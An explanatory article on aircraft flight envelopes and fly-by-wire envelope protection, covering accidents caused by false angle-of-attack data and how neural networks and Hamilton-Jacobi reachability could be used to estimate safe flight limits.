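# Neural networks and aircraft flight envelopes: learning the safe limits, keeping to them, and making the safety case

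## What is a flight envelope, and how do aircraft keep within it today?

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles, loads and other conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Aerodynamics sets some of its limits, since below a certain speed the wing cannot hold the aircraft up. Structural strength sets others, and so does control, because in some conditions the control surfaces have too little effect for the aircraft to recover. For most of the history of flight, pilots stayed inside the envelope by watching their instruments and heeding warnings. Since the late 1980s, manufacturers have built airliners whose computers keep the aircraft within many of these limits, a function called envelope protection. Engineers write and adjust this function by hand, but neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, could take over part of that work.

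### Speed against load factor

A flight envelope is usually drawn as a graph of load factor against speed, known as the V-n diagram. Load factor is lift divided by weight, in multiples of g. It is 1 g in steady level flight, higher in a turn or a pull-up, and negative when the wing pushes the aircraft downwards.

Lift follows the formula

*L* = ½ *ρV*²*SC*<sub>L</sub>

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C*<sub>L</sub> the lift coefficient. The lift coefficient grows with the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but only up to a critical value. Beyond that the air stops following the upper surface, lift falls away and the wing stalls. So at any speed there is a most that the wing can lift, and it rises with the square of the speed. If *V*<sub>s</sub> is the stall speed in level flight, where the most the wing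 can lift just equals the weight, then

*n*<sub>max</sub> = (*V* / *V*<sub>s</sub>)²

For example, an aircraft that stalls at 60 m/s in level flight can pull at most (75/60)² = 1.56 g at 75 m/s, and a pilot who pulls harder will stall it. It can't reach 2.5 g until it is flying at 60 × √2.5, or about 95 m/s. If it is designed to bear 2.5 g, a hard pull above that speed can overload the structure before the wing stalls. On the diagram, the limits form a rising curve on the left, a flat line across the top from 95 m/s onwards, and a vertical edge on the right at the highest permitted speed.

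The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, bases its strength rules for large aircraft on this diagram. The FAA's *Flight maneuvering envelope* requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the boundary. Another FAA rule sets the top edge at 2.1 + 24,000/(*W* + 10,000), where *W* is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, with a minimum of 2.5 g and no requirement to exceed 3.8 g. For an airliner of 222,000 pounds the formula gives 2.2, so the 2.5 g minimum applies, as it does to any aircraft heavier than 50,000 pounds. The structure must also bear −1 g at speeds up to the design cruising speed, and this requirement then falls linearly to zero at the design dive speed.

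Loads come from gusts as well as from the pilot's maneuvers. The FAA's *Gust and turbulence loads* (2012) has designers assume gusts of 56 feet per second (17 m/s) at sea level when the aircraft is at its design cruising speed, and gusts half as fast at the dive speed.

The load-factor rule allows designers to use lower load factors if the aircraft has features that make it impossible to exceed them in flight. A protection function in the aircraft's computers can therefore form part of the argument that a wing is strong enough, which makes a failure of that function more serious.

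### Limits that the diagram leaves out

A V-n diagram applies to only one weight and one configuration. If the example aircraft weighs 20% more, its stall speed rises from 60 to about 66 m/s, and the load factor available at 75 m/s drops from 1.56 to 1.30 g. The angle of attack at which it stalls does not change, so stall protection uses angle of attack rather than relying on speed alone.

The critical angle changes with flap setting, ice on the wing and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), among other things. At high altitude, the first sign of trouble is buffeting, a shaking that grows as the angle of attack increases. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) defines the limit there as the angle at which the shaking becomes bad enough to deter the crew, and this angle gets smaller as Mach number rises.

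Aircraft also have limits on pitch, bank and speed. In normal operation, the Airbus A350-900's flight control system keeps the nose between 30° above and 15° below the horizon and the bank within 67° either way, or within 45° when the aircraft is flying faster than its maximum operating speed (FAA, 2014). The bank limit is related to the load limit because a level turn at bank angle *φ* takes a load factor of 1/cos *φ*, which reaches 2.5 g at about 66°. According to conditions that the FAA proposed for the same aircraft, if the pilot holds the stick fully forward in a dive, the speed settles 10 knots below the design dive speed. When the pilot lets go, the speed falls back below the maximum operating speed.

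Sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side, has had less attention. Large sideslip angles put heavy loads on the fin. Yet Airbus (2023) lists protections for angle of attack, high speed, pitch, bank, load factor and low energy, with no separate entry for sideslip.

### How fly-by-wire protection works

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or yoke sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Envelope protection begins with the sensors. Small vanes or probes measure angle of attack, pressure probes measure airspeed, and gyroscopes and accelerometers measure attitude and load factor. The aircraft carries several of each, feeding separate channels, so that the computers can compare their readings.

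Flight computers commonly vote between channels by taking the middle value. If three sensors read 4.1°, 4.3° and 11.0°, the computers use 4.3°, and if the disagreement lasts, they stop using the third sensor. This works well when one reading is bad, but two sensors that fail in the same way can outvote a good one. Protection that acts on false data has contributed to accidents.

The control law is the set of equations that turns the pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. On Airbus airliners, moving the stick backwards commands a load factor rather than directly commanding an elevator angle. A centred stick commands 1 g. The computers compare the commanded load factor with the measured one and move the elevators to eliminate the difference.

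Suppose the pilot of the example aircraft pulls the stick all the way back. At 120 m/s the computers can treat this as a request for 2.5 g and deliver it. At 75 m/s the wing cannot produce 2.5 g, and a control law that kept raising the nose to reach it would stall the aircraft. The law therefore has to switch to a different target near the limit. The FAA (2013) described this in an Embraer fly-by-wire jet, whose control laws change significantly as the aircraft approaches a limit on angle of attack, load factor, bank, pitch or speed. Near a stall, the new target is an angle of attack. When the pilot holds the stick against its rear stop, the aircraft settles at an angle that the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR call the alpha limit. Special conditions are extra rules for a design feature that the general rules do not cover. The alpha limit is below the stalling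 angle, so the pilot in the example gets somewhat less than 1.56 g and keeps control.

The A321neo XLR has a second function, alpha floor, which advances the throttles automatically when the angle of attack passes a set value, because limiting the elevators does not stop an aircraft from losing speed. Several protections can act at once, as when an aircraft is slow, steeply banked and pulling hard, so designers have to decide which takes priority.

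These protections depend on working sensors and computers, so the design includes simpler laws to fall back on. Airbus states that the protections of "normal law" remain after any single system failure, but that some or all can be lost after certain multiple failures. The aircraft then drops to "alternate law". A later Airbus article (2023) explains that in this law the pilot must keep the limits in mind and avoid overstress or overspeed manually. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, the last electronic stage is a direct mode with no protections, in which moving the stick directly moves the control surfaces. Boeing's system has similar stages. Airways describes a secondary mode without most of the protections, and a direct mode below it.

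Because the A321neo XLR cannot stall while its stall protection works, the FAA does not require a stall warning in normal operation. It does require one after any failure of the protection that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable. A crew may therefore get its first stall warning in the aircraft when the computers are no longer preventing stalls.

Airbus credits envelope protection with an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners that have it. The figure comes from a manufacturer describing its own product, and newer aircraft also differ from older ones in training, displays and engines. It is good evidence that these aircraft lose control less often, but not of how much envelope protection contributed to the drop.

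### Hard limits and soft limits

A limit is hard if the pilot cannot override it and soft if the pilot can cross it with deliberate effort. Airbus chose hard limits for its fly-by-wire airliners, and Boeing chose soft ones. Rogers (1999) explained the difference in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, written for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that wanted pilots to keep final authority. In normal law, an Airbus prevents the pilot from stalling, overbanking, overstressing or overspeeding it. In a Boeing 777, the yoke becomes heavier as a limit approaches, and visual and aural warnings come on. A pilot who keeps pulling can still exceed the limit. The 777 also has a guarded overhead switch that shuts off the primary flight computers.

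The contrast is clearest when an aircraft is too close to the ground. After a terrain warning, the Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, selects full thrust and lets the computers find the best angle of attack or load factor. The 777 procedure at the time had the pilot raise the nose to 20° and then hold it just short of the stall, guided by a marker on the display and a shaking yoke. Flight tests of an A330 and a 777 found no distinct advantage for either in the basic manoeuvre. In Rogers's view, the Airbus gives a repeatable result with little skill but may keep the pilot from using all the available lift, which a pilot who flies accurately enough can use in the Boeing.

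Hardware may have influenced the choice as much as philosophy did. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan which suggested that rising stick forces work poorly on a controller with little travel, such as the Airbus sidestick. That would have made soft limits hard to build into the sidestick.

A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots considered a general rule on whether pilots should be able to override these functions, but decided against it. Its report, the FAA's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), leaves that to be decided for each function separately. The group used "protection" for all of these functions and "limiting" for those that the pilot cannot override.

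### How designers set the limits

Engineers find the numbers largely through flight tests. Airbus describes high-speed tuning in two stages. Test pilots first fly in direct law, which has no protection, and increase the angle of attack at a series of Mach numbers to find the limit at each. They then repeat the manoeuvres in normal law, up to full back stick, while engineers adjust the protection to allow as much manoeuvring as possible without letting the aircraft exceed the limit. At high Mach numbers, Airbus sets the maximum angle the aircraft can reach well below the limit, where buffeting is still mild.

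The margin matters because an aircraft can overshoot its angle-of-attack limit. When the pilot slows gently and eases the stick back, the angle rises slowly and stops at the limit, but after a sharp pull the aircraft is already rotating when the protection acts, so it goes slightly past. Tests for the A321neo XLR therefore start with the aircraft slowing by 1 knot per second until the stick reaches its stop, in straight flight and in 30° turns, and progress to the fastest entry the aircraft can achieve. Pilots repeat the tests at gentler rates with ice on the wings.

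Limits must keep the aircraft out of danger without taking away manoeuvres that the crew may need. Older aircraft with mechanical controls could exceed their design loads over much of the envelope, and the FAA noted that some pilots had come to count on being able to do so in an emergency. For the A350 it therefore required the load limiter to leave at least 2.5 g available with the flaps retracted and 2.0 g with them out. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR states more generally that protection must not "unduly limit the maneuvering capability of the airplane".

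### Three regions that are easy to confuse

The limits in an aircraft's documents are numbers: a maximum speed, a maximum load factor, and so on. An aircraft can be inside all of them and already beyond saving. Suppose the example aircraft has a maximum speed of 180 m/s and is flying at 178 m/s in a 30° dive. The pilot pulls out at the full 2.5 g. Gravity goes on accelerating the aircraft until the nose is level and, if we ignore drag, the speed grows by a factor of

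(2.5 − cos 30°) / (2.5 − 1) = 1.09

to 194 m/s. Unless drag absorbs nearly all of that gain, no permitted pull-up will keep the aircraft within its speed limit.

The safe set leaves out such states. It contains only the states from which some available control action can keep the aircraft within its limits for the whole period considered. Finding the set takes a model of the aircraft's motion and a lot of mathematics, because you have to work out what the aircraft could do next from every state.

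A neural network adds a third region, the conditions covered by its training data, which can differ from both of the others. Data from routine airline flights would cover a small part of the safe set, because airliners spend nearly all their time near 1 g with little bank. Simulator data could extend far past the stall, into states where the simulator is unreliable. A network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the output may not show that the input was unfamiliar.

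### What a neural network is, and what it could do here

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes the results as its inputs. A small network with four inputs (say Mach number, weight, flap setting and angle of attack), two layers of 64 units and a single output has 4,545 adjustable constants. An engineer can look up the angle-of-attack limit at Mach 0.8 in a table and ask the test pilots about it, but none of the network's constants is that limit.

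In supervised learning, the network learns from examples with known answers. Engineers might collect a million flight states, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" using a simulation. A training program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers then test the network on examples they held back from training. A high score can be misleading if the test states are spread evenly over the envelope, because most of them lie far from any edge, where even a crude guess would be right. A network that is right 99% of the time may make all its mistakes in the narrow band near the edge, where accuracy matters most.

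In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from numerical rewards instead of a list of right answers. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each step. The training program adjusts the controller to raise its expected total reward over a flight. Engineers might reward it for following a course and subtract points for exceeding 2.5 g. The trained controller may still exceed 2.5 g when the reward for staying on course outweighs the penalty.

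Engineers might use a neural network for any of three jobs. The first is to estimate the boundary of the flight envelope. The network takes in the aircraft's state and outputs either whether that state is safe or how far it is from the boundary, and a display or a conventional protection law then uses the result. This is attractive because today's limits are largely fixed in advance, whereas damage during a flight can change what the aircraft can do. The network can wrongly classify an unsafe state as safe, which is a false clearance. It can also classify a safe state as unsafe, a false restriction that needlessly limits how the aircraft can manoeuvre.

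A neural network could also act as the protection law, taking the pilot's command and outputting a limited version. Its errors would then go straight to the control surfaces, and test pilots and engineers, who now tune the law by adjusting individual parameters, would have to tune it through training data or rewards.

The network could instead fly the aircraft as a learned controller, while a separate safety filter checks each command and changes any that would take the aircraft out of the safe set. The network could then often issue unsafe commands without endangering the aircraft, provided that the filter has the right boundary and acts in time.

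## What has gone wrong when envelope protection acted on false data?

Envelope protection that receives false sensor readings can push the nose down in normal flight or do nothing while the wing stalls, and both have happened to airliners. Qantas 72, XL Airways 888T, Lufthansa 1829 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes all involved false angle-of-attack data. In all five cases, the computers used no machine learning and followed only rules that engineers had written.

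### Protection that acted when it should not

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to fail. These units supply the flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack, attitude and other data. The faulty unit sent out spikes, which were brief, wildly wrong values, and marked them as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The investigators did not find the trigger.

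The A330's computers normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings and kept the third as a check. To filter out spikes, they held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds if either of the first two strayed too far from the middle value of the three. If the stray reading lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the unit it came from. Otherwise they went back to the average after 1.2 seconds and treated the next readings as valid. After a short spike, a second one could therefore get through if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

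This happened two minutes after the fault began. Airbus reproduced the event in simulation with a true angle of 2.3° and a second spike of 50.6°, which gave an average of about 26°. The angle-of-attack protection ordered 4° of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters pitch-up at high Mach numbers added another 6°. The captain pulled back immediately, but according to the ATSB his stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the load factor fell to −0.8 g, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth and landed.

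The fault in the rule had caused no other pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The ATSB judged this to be within the probability that certification rules allow for an event of that severity. Airbus had missed the fault in its peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection waits 2 seconds before acting. This reduced the danger, because the computers would reject a unit before a spike could last that long.

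Ice caused the false readings on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4.5° as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet. The A321's computers monitor all three vanes but calculate with the first two unless they have rejected one of those two.

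The frozen readings did no harm for several minutes, because 4.5° was a plausible angle for the climb. But as the aircraft's Mach number rose, the angle that triggers protection fell, reaching 4.2° at Mach 0.675, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection immediately activated and lowered the nose.

Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack and the protection eases off. A frozen vane gives the same reading at any angle, so the nose-down command continued. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, yet the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower than where the descent began.

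To stay level, the captain had to keep commanding an angle of attack above the threshold, which took about two-thirds of full back stick. At a higher Mach number, the largest angle he could command might have fallen below 4.5°, which would have been less than the frozen reading even with the stick fully back. Airbus warned operators a month later that the nose-down movement might not stop even with full back stick.

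The crew's handbook had no procedure for this. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who first suggested switching off air data unit 3, the only one with a working vane. Switching it off changed nothing. Almost an hour after the upset, the crew switched off unit 2 instead. The aircraft went into alternate law, the protection stopped, and they could let go of the stick. Nobody was hurt in the incident.

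### Protection that was missing when the crew relied on it

Six years earlier, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on an Airbus A320. XL Airways Germany flight 888T was a check flight from Perpignan on 27 November 2008, before the aircraft went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by members of the BEA, the French investigation bureau, reports that a maintenance workshop had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors, froze during the cruise and jammed their vanes at about 4°.

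One item on the crew's list was to check that the angle-of-attack protection worked, by slowing down until it intervened. Airbus's manual requires such checks to be done at 10,000 feet or higher, with a briefing on the speeds at which each protection should appear. The crew were improvising because air traffic control had refused some of their earlier manoeuvres. They began the check at about 4,000 feet, during the approach, without reviewing the limits. The Flight Safety Foundation gives a detailed account of the BEA's findings.

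The captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited for the computers to stop the angle of attack from rising. The computers did not intervene because the frozen vanes were giving them readings of about 4°. The frozen vanes had also caused errors in the markings on the speed display that show where protection begins.

The third vane still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged. The computers registered this as a failure of all three air data units and switched to direct law, which has no automatic trim, and the captain did not trim by hand. The nose rose past 50°, the aircraft lost almost all its speed, and it hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing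 all seven people on board.

The jammed vanes gave nearly the same reading on both flights. The A321 was fast, so its threshold had fallen below that reading and the computers acted to prevent a stall that was not coming. They did not prevent a real stall on the A320, which was flying slowly and had a threshold well above 4°. If a neural network had made these errors, the A321's would be a false restriction and the A320's a false clearance. A false restriction can also be harmful. The A321 lost 4,000 feet because the computers moved the elevators in response to it.

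Computers can also withdraw protection when they correctly recognise bad data. Air France 447, another A330, was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 when its airspeed probes became blocked. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* recounts how the flight control system rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a law with fewer protections, as its designers intended. The startled pilot pulled the nose up steeply and the aircraft stalled, killing all 228 people on board. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because making a system quicker to reject suspect data reduces the risk that it will act on a false reading, as happened on Qantas 72, but leaves the crew without protection more often.

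### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software behind the two 737 MAX accidents, had only one action, which was to push the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the stabiliser. It was not full envelope protection because it did not hold the aircraft within limits on angle of attack, load factor, bank or speed. It is still instructive because it could move a powerful control surface without the pilots' command, and Flightradar24 notes that it did so on data from a single angle-of-attack sensor.

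Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). The Indonesian investigators' account, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), begins with a faulty sensor that mechanics had installed before the previous flight. The crew of that flight had similar trouble but recorded the defect incompletely, and nobody fixed it. On flight 610, the false reading repeatedly activated MCAS, and the pilots, who had not been told the system existed, lost control.

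Boeing had assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to such a change within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about crew response were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly. The investigators also found these assumptions inconsistent with the failure's "major" rating, which is two steps below "catastrophic".

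Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators' *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (EAIB, 2022) attributes four uncommanded pitch-downs to false data from one sensor. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, agrees that the false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. It concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. It also noted that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash, so the airline, and perhaps the crew, had a warning that the crew in the first accident did not.

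### Why three sensors were not enough

MCAS had no second reading to compare with the false one. The Airbus aircraft had three sensors each, but comparing sensors protects an aircraft only if they fail separately. On both the A320 and the A321, two vanes were exposed to the same water and cold, and they froze at nearly the same angle because the aircraft was flying steadily. On the A321, the computers eventually rejected the third sensor, whose reading was correct.

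According to the ATSB, Airbus knew when it developed the A330 that if two angle-of-attack values went wrong together by similar amounts, the computers would reject the correct one. It considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". Seven weeks after Qantas 72, two angle-of-attack vanes froze together on the XL Airways A320.

After the Lufthansa incident, the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributed the jamming to water freezing under part of the vane. *Navigation* (2015), a directive from the European regulator EASA, replaced the previous December's emergency instructions with rules on changing the sensors. Better sensors make it less likely that several will fail in the same way. Computers could also check whether each vane's reading changes over time, instead of only comparing it with the other vanes. The A321's recorded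 angle of attack stayed at 4.5° for an hour and a half, which a working vane would not do in normal flight. Engineers can also use the lift formula to estimate angle of attack from speed, weight and load factor, though the estimate fails if the airspeed is wrong too.

The computers can share a fault as well. An A330 has three primary flight computers. After the first pitch-down on Qantas 72, control passed from computer 1 to computer 3 and then to computer 2, which was in charge during the second pitch-down and applied the same rule to the same kind of spikes. A spare computer could take over from a broken one, but all three ran the same program and so had the same mistake.

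### Should pilots be able to override the limits?

The best argument for letting pilots override a limit is that they may recognize false data that the computers fail to detect. On Qantas 72, the captain had seen his airspeed and altitude readings fluctuate before the first pitch-down, and was already flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The computers kept using the faulty unit, and for 1.8 seconds their command overrode his. The Lufthansa pilots spent almost an hour pulling against a function they did not know how to turn off. Designers cannot foresee every failure, and the pilot may be the only one able to respond to those they miss.

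Supporters of override also cite China Airlines flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 fell out of control from 41,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the maximum load expected in airline service. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. A 2.5 g limiter might have left the crew too little height to recover. But working protection against excessive bank and speed might well have prevented the dive.

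The case for hard limits is that pilots cross limits by mistake far more often than by choice, usually when startled and short of time. Air France 447 is the strongest example. A qualified crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly normally and held it in the stall despite the warnings. A crew in that state might not respond to the heavier controls and extra warnings of a soft limit. A hard limit also makes an escape from terrain easier to fly. But the Air France aircraft had hard limits and lost them when its airspeed data failed. The accident is good evidence that protection is useful while the sensors work, but it doesn't show that a hard limit would survive their failure.

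The MCAS accidents weaken the case for override. The pilots could oppose MCAS with the trim switches on the yoke or cut off the electric trim motor altogether, but two crews still lost control. An override is of little use to a crew who do not understand what is moving the aircraft, or who work it out too late. The Lufthansa crew had time to look for an answer because they were at high altitude and could hold the aircraft level.

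Airbus responded to that incident with a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, which forces the aircraft into alternate law and so disables the protection. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. In effect, pilots gained an override for a hard limit, though a less direct one than the guarded switch in the Boeing 777. The accidents are evidence for combining limits that a startled pilot cannot pull through with a simple, well-practised way to switch the protection off. Even that combination would not have helped on Qantas 72, because the first pitch-down command lasted less than 2 seconds.

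### What carries over to a learned boundary, and what is new

A learned boundary would depend on the same vanes and probes. If the computers passed it an angle of attack of 26° when the true angle was 2.3°, even a perfectly trained network would classify the state as unsafe, and the protection would push the nose down as it did on Qantas 72. If two frozen vanes supplied a reading of 4°, the network would classify the state as safe even though the aircraft was about to stall. Its score on ordinary test data would not reveal either problem.

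A network that also took in speed, weight, pitch and load factor might do better, because it could learn that 26° does not fit steady flight at cruising speed. It would need examples of faulty data to learn this reliably, and the faults that matter most may be too rare to provide them. The type of unit that malfunctioned on Qantas 72 had shown that fault only three times in 128 million hours of operation. Engineers can add simulated faults to the training data, but only those they think of.

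Neural networks add a new difficulty because they have no written rule to read or correct. After Qantas 72, investigators could read the A330's rule, find the gap at 1.2 seconds and show that it explained the recorded elevator movements. Airbus then redesigned the rule, and the ATSB said that the same type of accident would not happen again. Engineers could retrain a network on the case that went wrong, but this would change weights that affect its other outputs too, so they would have to test the whole network again. A written rule doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find its faults beforehand. The A330's reviewers missed this one, and it stayed in service for about 15 years. But a written rule does make a fault much easier to explain and remove once it has appeared.

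A network's errors may also be scattered. The A330's fault was a single condition that could be described in one sentence, so engineers could work out when it would occur. A network's false clearances could lie in many small pockets of the state space (all possible combinations of speed, angle, weight and so on) with nothing obvious in common. If test pilots found the learned boundary correct at Mach 0.70 and Mach 0.80, they could not assume it was correct at 0.75. Running the same network on three computers would not help, because all three would make the same errors.

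## How is a safe envelope defined and computed without learning?

Control engineers were calculating safe envelopes from equations of motion long before anyone tried to learn them with neural networks. These calculations can provide labelled examples for training a network and a standard to test it against. They work well for models with three or four variables, but require too much computation for a complete aircraft. They also require a precise definition of "safe", and a list of limits is not enough.

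### Why a limit on each variable is not enough

Take an aircraft with an angle-of-attack limit of 15°. Its angle is 12° and rising at 10°/s when the flight computers apply full nose-down elevator, which slows the rise by 20°/s². The rise stops after half a second, and by then the angle has grown by

10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5°

to 14.5°. That is just inside the limit, but only if the elevator acts at once. If the sensors, computers and actuators together take 0.2 s to respond, the angle grows by another 2° in the meantime and peaks at 16.5°. To stay within 15°, the recovery has to start by 10.5°.

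Damage changes this number. An aircraft that has lost half its nose-down control power can slow the rise by only 10°/s². The overshoot doubles to 5° and the delay still adds 2°, so the recovery has to start by 8°. If the computers still started it at 10.5°, the angle would reach 17.5°.

Adding a second limit, on how fast the angle may rise, does not solve the problem. At 2°/s the undamaged aircraft needs only 0.5° to stop the rise, so it can safely fly at 14.5°. But if the rule allowed any angle up to 14.5° and any rate up to 10°/s, the aircraft could reach both at once, which is unsafe. Lowering the angle limit to 10.5° would make the rule safe, but the aircraft would lose 4° that it could use whenever the angle was changing slowly.

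### The safe set

The correct boundary for this aircraft is a curve that links the two variables. If *α* is the angle of attack and *r* is the rate at which it is rising, the undamaged aircraft can stay within its limit as long as

*α* + 0.2*r* + *r*²/40 ≤ 15

The states that satisfy this condition form the safe set, from which some control action can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

The definition requires only that a suitable action exists. An aircraft inside the safe set will cross a limit if its pilot or controller takes no such action, so knowing the set does not by itself make a controller safe.

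The same action also has to satisfy every limit. A slow aircraft near the ground might be able to avoid a stall by lowering its nose or avoid the ground by raising it, but not both. It would be in the safe set for each limit but not in the safe set for the two together, so engineers can't compute a set for each limit and take the overlap.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by calculating, for every state, how close the aircraft will come to a limit if the controls do the best they can against the worst disturbance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain the theory in a tutorial. It starts from a model of the aircraft's motion:

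d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)

Here *x* is the state (the list of all the variables in the model), *u* is the control input, and *d* is the disturbance, such as a gust. The function *f* gives the rate at which each variable changes. Engineers put bounds on *u* because an elevator can move only so far, and on *d* because the calculation needs a maximum gust strength.

They then choose a function *h*(*x*) that measures the margin to the limits. It is positive inside them, zero at a limit and negative outside. In the pitch example, *h* is 15 − *α*. With several limits, it is the smallest of the separate margins. The value function is

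*V*(*x*, *t*) = min<sub>*δ*</sub> max<sub>*u*</sub> min<sub>*t* ≤ *τ* ≤ *T*</sub> *h*(*x*(*τ*))

The right-hand part is the smallest margin at any moment *τ* between the present time *t* and the end of the period, *T*. The control *u* makes that margin as large as possible. The symbol *δ* stands for a rule that picks the disturbance to make the margin as small as possible. (Mathematicians write "inf" and "sup" for the two outer operations, since an exact minimum or maximum may not exist.)

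The rule can respond to the current control input but not to later ones. Wind does not react to a pilot, but as Bansal and colleagues point out, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does, so a guarantee has to cover it.

The safe set is the region where *V* is zero or more, following the convention in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026). Other papers reverse the signs. The minimum over *τ* is needed because an aircraft that exceeded 15° and came back within the limit before *T* would pass a test of only the final moment.

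Without the delay, the value function for a rising angle in the pitch example is *V* = 15 − *α* − *r*²/40. At 12° and 10°/s, *V* is 0.5°, so the state is safe. If turbulence can push the nose up by as much as 5°/s², only 15°/s² of the control power is left to slow the rise. The overshoot then grows to 3.3° and *V* falls to −0.3°, which puts the same state outside the safe set.

Few aircraft models are simple enough to have a formula for *V*, so a computer has to solve an equation for it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls it a variational form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. With the signs used here it is

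min { *h*(*x*) − *V*, ∂*V*/∂*t* + max<sub>*u*</sub> min<sub>*d*</sub> ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) } = 0

∂*V*/∂*t* is the rate at which *V* changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient ∇*V* is the slope of *V* along each state variable, so ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which *V* changes because the aircraft's state changes. The solver starts at time *T*, where *V* equals *h*, and works backwards. At each step it lowers *V* in the states from which even the best control leads to a smaller margin. The first term keeps *V* from exceeding the aircraft's current margin.

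The pitch example with turbulence illustrates the equation. In that example *V* = 15 − *α* − *r*²/30, so its slope is −1 in the angle and −*r*/15 in the rate. During the best recovery the angle rises at *r* and the rate falls by 15°/s². The rate of change of *V* is therefore (−1)(*r*) + (−*r*/15)(−15) = −*r* + *r* = 0. The margin shrinks during the recovery, but *V* stays constant because *V* already accounts for the overshoot.

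The solution gives a recovery manoeuvre as well as a boundary, since the best control in any state is the one that raises *V* fastest. But the method assumes that the flight computers have an accurate measurement of *x*. On the XL Airways A320, the two frozen vanes would have caused them to look up *V* for the wrong state.

### Why the grid grows so fast

The solver stores *V* on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 20 values for each variable and 8 bytes for each grid point, the grid grows like this:

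| State variables | Grid points | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 3 kilobytes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1.3 megabytes |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 10 gigabytes |
| 12 | 4.1 million billion | 33 petabytes |

A basic model of a rigid aircraft has twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. With 20 grid points per variable, each extra variable makes the grid 20 times larger. Computing time grows even faster. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) gives it as proportional to *N*<sup>*n*+1</sup> for *n* variables with *N* grid points each, so doubling the resolution of a seven-variable grid would take 2⁸, or 256, times as long. The paper reports that envelope researchers had managed four variables directly and six by splitting the problem into parts.

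Splitting works when a model's variables form smaller groups with limited links between them. Bansal and colleagues report results for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover. If the groups don't separate cleanly, engineers can treat a linking variable as a disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

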